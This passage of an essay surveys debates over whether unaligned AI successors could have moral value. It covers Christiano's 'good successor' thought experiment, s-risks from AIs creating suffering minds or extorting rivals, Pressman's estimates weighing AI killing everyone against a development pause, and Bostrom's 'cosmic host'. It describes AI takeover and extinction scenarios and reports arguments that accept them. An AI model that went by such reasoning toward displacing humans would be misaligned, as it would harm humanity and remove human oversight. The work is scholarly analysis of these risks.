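In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be "good successors". By his definition, an AI is a good successor if we should prefer handing it control to taking a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, a future under a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

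Christiano distinguishes whether an AI deserves our sympathy from whether it wants good things. A conscious AI could suffer if we mistreated it and still do nothing worthwhile with the universe. For the long run, he cares mostly about what the AI wants, because that determines what happens to all the other stars. People who expect to be happy with whatever AIs choose tend to think of them as children. Christiano finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of some strange equivalent of profit.

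*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes this discussion but takes a more hopeful view. It suggests that many people think unaligned AI would have so little value because they picture a paperclip maximiser, or something equally alien with random preferences. This is a fair reason not to judge all unaligned AIs by the worst example, but it doesn't show that better ones are common.

Christiano proposes a deliberately outlandish plan to show that some unaligned successors would be good. We would simulate the Earth, rerunning evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and give them control of it. If every civilisation did this, each would get another's world in place of its own. He thinks this would be better for everyone than a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

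The plan fails if some civilisations cheat. Suppose there are 100, half of them kind and half selfish, and building their own AI would destroy one in ten. The selfish ones keep their worlds, and 45 survive. The kind ones hand over their 50 worlds at random, so kind strangers get only 25, fewer than the 45 that kind civilisations would have had by keeping their own. Christiano proposes testing the simulated civilisation first, and handing over control only if its members would do the same for others. If the test were perfect, kind civilisations would hold all 50 of the worlds given away.

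He adds that we might be inside such a test. A commenter doubted that we could predict an alien society's choices well enough, and thought predicting them might be about as hard as aligning an AI. Rerunning evolution could also cause enormous animal suffering.

The thought experiment makes a good case for trusting some strangers who evolved much as we did, but a misaligned AI has no such history. Of the three imagined galaxies, only the one with the curious civilisation looks like it might contain a good successor, and that civilisation's indifference to its makers is a bad sign for how it would treat anyone else. Christiano roughly guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover 25 per cent of the expected value lost by failing at alignment, though he said more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. He still preferred aligned AI, because it would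 leave us time to decide what we want.

### Worse than empty

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that some futures would be worse than having nobody at all. They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. Suffering could reach this scale even if most minds did not suffer. The paper cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in 100 trillion of these lived in misery, they would be about as numerous as all the humans who have ever lived.

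The paperclip maker with sentient workers shows how this could happen without malice. Pain guides behaviour in many animals, so it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI that didn't care about suffering might build workers that feel pain if this was the most efficient way to control them.

Happiness might be less useful to it. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's idea that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and build up skills and friendships. A worker whose owner supplies everything it needs has little use for friends. They also quote a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which a worker labours painfully on a treadmill, and its next break, decades away, will also be its death.

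An AI could also do harm in pursuit of knowledge. It might simulate its makers in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious, then delete them when an experiment ended. Sotala and Gloor suggest that it might also simulate the evolution of life to find out where the Great Filter lies and whether to expect rivals. If the simulated animals could feel, this would repeat hundreds of millions of years of hunger and fear. A civilisation that valued knowledge but cared only about its own members could run such simulations on a larger scale than an AI built to make paperclips.

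Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides suffering into three kinds. "Incidental" suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. "Agential" suffering is suffering that someone inflicts on purpose. AIs might threaten to create suffering minds to extort something from a rival that cared about them. "Natural" suffering happens without anyone's intervention, and it would continue if an AI left living planets alone, perhaps out of respect for them.

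Nobody knows how likely these outcomes are. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create vast numbers that do. If suffering needs a particular kind of self-awareness, it might create few or none, and a highly capable AI might find a way to control its workers without making them suffer. Sotala and Gloor also report an argument by Carl Shulman that a civilisation might use some of its resources to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which could outweigh everything else. This could improve the balance if the civilisation had even a little benevolence, which an AI that cared only about making paperclips would lack.

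People who agree on the probabilities might still disagree about whether such a galaxy would be better than an empty one. Suppose an unaligned AI has a 70 per cent chance of creating nothing that matters, a 25 per cent chance of creating something half as good as the best human future, and a 5 per cent chance of creating something as bad as that future would be good. The expected value is 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.075, slightly better than an empty galaxy. Someone who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness gets 0.125 − 0.15 = −0.025, and should prefer the empty galaxy.

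### Where the views part

| What matters most | Paperclips, no experience | Paperclips, feeling workers | Curious and cooperative AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the whole of human value | Almost nothing of worth | Almost nothing good, and perhaps much harm | Good only if the AIs share enough of our other values |
| Having someone there to benefit | Uninhabited | Inhabited, but perhaps all work and no joy | Good if the AIs are conscious and enjoy their lives |
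| An AI that wants good things | A bad successor | A bad successor, though the workers deserve sympathy | Possibly a good successor, depending on how it treats others |
| Avoiding severe suffering | Neither good nor bad | Possibly far worse than empty | Depends on what it does to the minds it uses or studies |

The views come closest to agreeing about the paperclip galaxy in which nothing has experiences. A commenter on Christiano's post still preferred it to an empty galaxy because it would at least be a permanent mark left by its makers, though nobody would be there to see it.

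**Consciousness.** If the curious AIs had no experiences, Bostrom would see their civilisation as no better than the paperclips. AIs that were conscious at first could stop being so if they found that they worked better without consciousness and didn't value it for itself. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes a suggestion by the astronomer Milan Ćirković that consciousness and intelligence are useful mainly for dealing with surprises, and might fade in a civilisation that had fully adapted to its surroundings. Defenders of unaligned AI point out that AIs could also be more conscious than we are.

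Yudkowsky thinks that the standard by which we judge a future exists only in human brains. Even if he is right, we can still value things that aren't human, as when we are glad of another creature's pleasure without wanting what it wants. Whether we approve of the curious civilisation therefore depends on how we value beings unlike us, and people differ on that.

People who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about the value of such a galaxy, because they may disagree about whether repeating an experience adds value. If 10³⁰ identical minds all enjoyed the same blissful minute, someone who counts only total happiness would consider the galaxy magnificent, while someone who thinks exact repetition adds nothing would value it no more than one mind enjoying that minute.

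### How likely a successor is to share our values

In 2025 the writer John David Pressman estimated how likely AI successors were to have several of these qualities. He gave them an 80 per cent chance of being conscious, 90 per cent of being more than one mind, 99 per cent of caring about each other, 90 per cent of getting bored in a way we would value, 80 per cent of not simply seizing their own reward, and 90 per cent of continuing to learn. Multiplying these gives 46 per cent, which he lowered to about a third because his list was incomplete.

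Multiplying the six figures assumes that the qualities are independent. With the same figures, the chance of having all six qualities could be as low as 29 per cent if no two were ever missing together, or as high as 80 per cent if their absences overlapped as much as possible.

Pressman also multiplied the chances that each quality would be missing, and got about 4 in 10 million for a paperclip maximiser that retained nothing of value. This is a weak answer to Yudkowsky, who thinks losing one quality can be enough, because Pressman's own figures give a 54 per cent chance of losing at least one. Another commenter objected that an AI could be conscious, learn constantly and avoid getting stuck, and still turn the galaxy into paperclips.

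Boredom shows how hard such qualities are to judge. Pressman expects any working AI to have something like it, because language models easily get stuck repeating themselves and need a way to stop. Yudkowsky had argued that most possible AIs would explore only while it was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. A paperclip maximiser might make and test a million designs before settling on one. If it then made 10⁴¹ clips, only one in 10³⁵ would have been an experiment.

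Pressman's optimism also rests on AIs learning from human culture and on evidence that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. He accepts that an AI could understand the world much as we do and still have almost any goal. His argument could show at most that AIs elsewhere resemble their own makers.

He used his estimates to compare two risks. One was a 15 per cent chance that war during a long pause in AI development would permanently end industrial civilisation. The other was a 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone and go on to build a future 70 per cent as good as ours could have been. Nearly all the value lies in the distant future, so the risk of war reduces expected value by about 15 per cent, and the risk from AI reduces it by 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 per cent.

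Pressman said he would reverse his choice if the AI were a paperclip maximiser. His figures do not support this, because a 10 per cent chance of losing everything is still better than a 15 per cent chance of losing nearly everything. The reversal makes sense only if a universe run by a paperclip maximiser is worse than an empty one. It could be, if the AI created suffering minds or prevented other civilisations from arising. But if the silent sky means that other civilisations are very rare, the AI would have few to prevent.

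### Norms that older civilisations might hold

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) considers whose standards should count if other beings have standards too. Bostrom calls the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale the "cosmic host", which might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the people running a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite or one of many. The silence around us is therefore weak evidence against a host.

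Members of the host might share norms, as countries share the Geneva Conventions. Even members too far apart to communicate could cooperate by predicting each other's choices. Bostrom argues that we would have reason to respect such norms, much as guests follow house rules. Older minds might also know more about morality than we do, or morality might partly consist of these norms.

He concludes that we should try to make any superintelligence we build a good "cosmic citizen" that is modest, cooperative and respectful of these norms. By this standard, a paperclip maker that kept to its fair share of the universe might do better than a curious civilisation that took everything it could reach, even if only the curious civilisation had a life worth living.

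The host's power would not make its preferences good, particularly if some of its members gained that power by killing their makers. The argument from greater knowledge is also weak if the orthogonality thesis is right, because an excellent planner may have no interest in morality.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* examines the assumptions behind the idea. Older civilisations must be rational in some sense we would recognise, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the wider universe. Some of those preferences must give us a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each of these five conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about 33 per cent. The post also argues that a rule which holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is domination rather than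 a norm. In its early tests, the answers from different families of language models leaned in different directions, and they kept returning to human concerns even when the instructions encouraged a wider view. These results give little support to the hope that AIs will converge on cosmic norms, though today's models are far from superintelligent.

Bostrom considers it possible that nearly all failures of alignment, in every civilisation, produce AIs with the same goal. A host made up mostly of such AIs might want us to fail too, since our failure would give it another ally. If failures instead produced many competing AIs that each wanted as much as possible, the host might prefer us to succeed, because human wants are fairly easy to satisfy. Most of us, for example, would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. Even AIs whose goals can be described in the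 same words might not be allies. If each wants a high reward for itself, none of them gains when another gets one.
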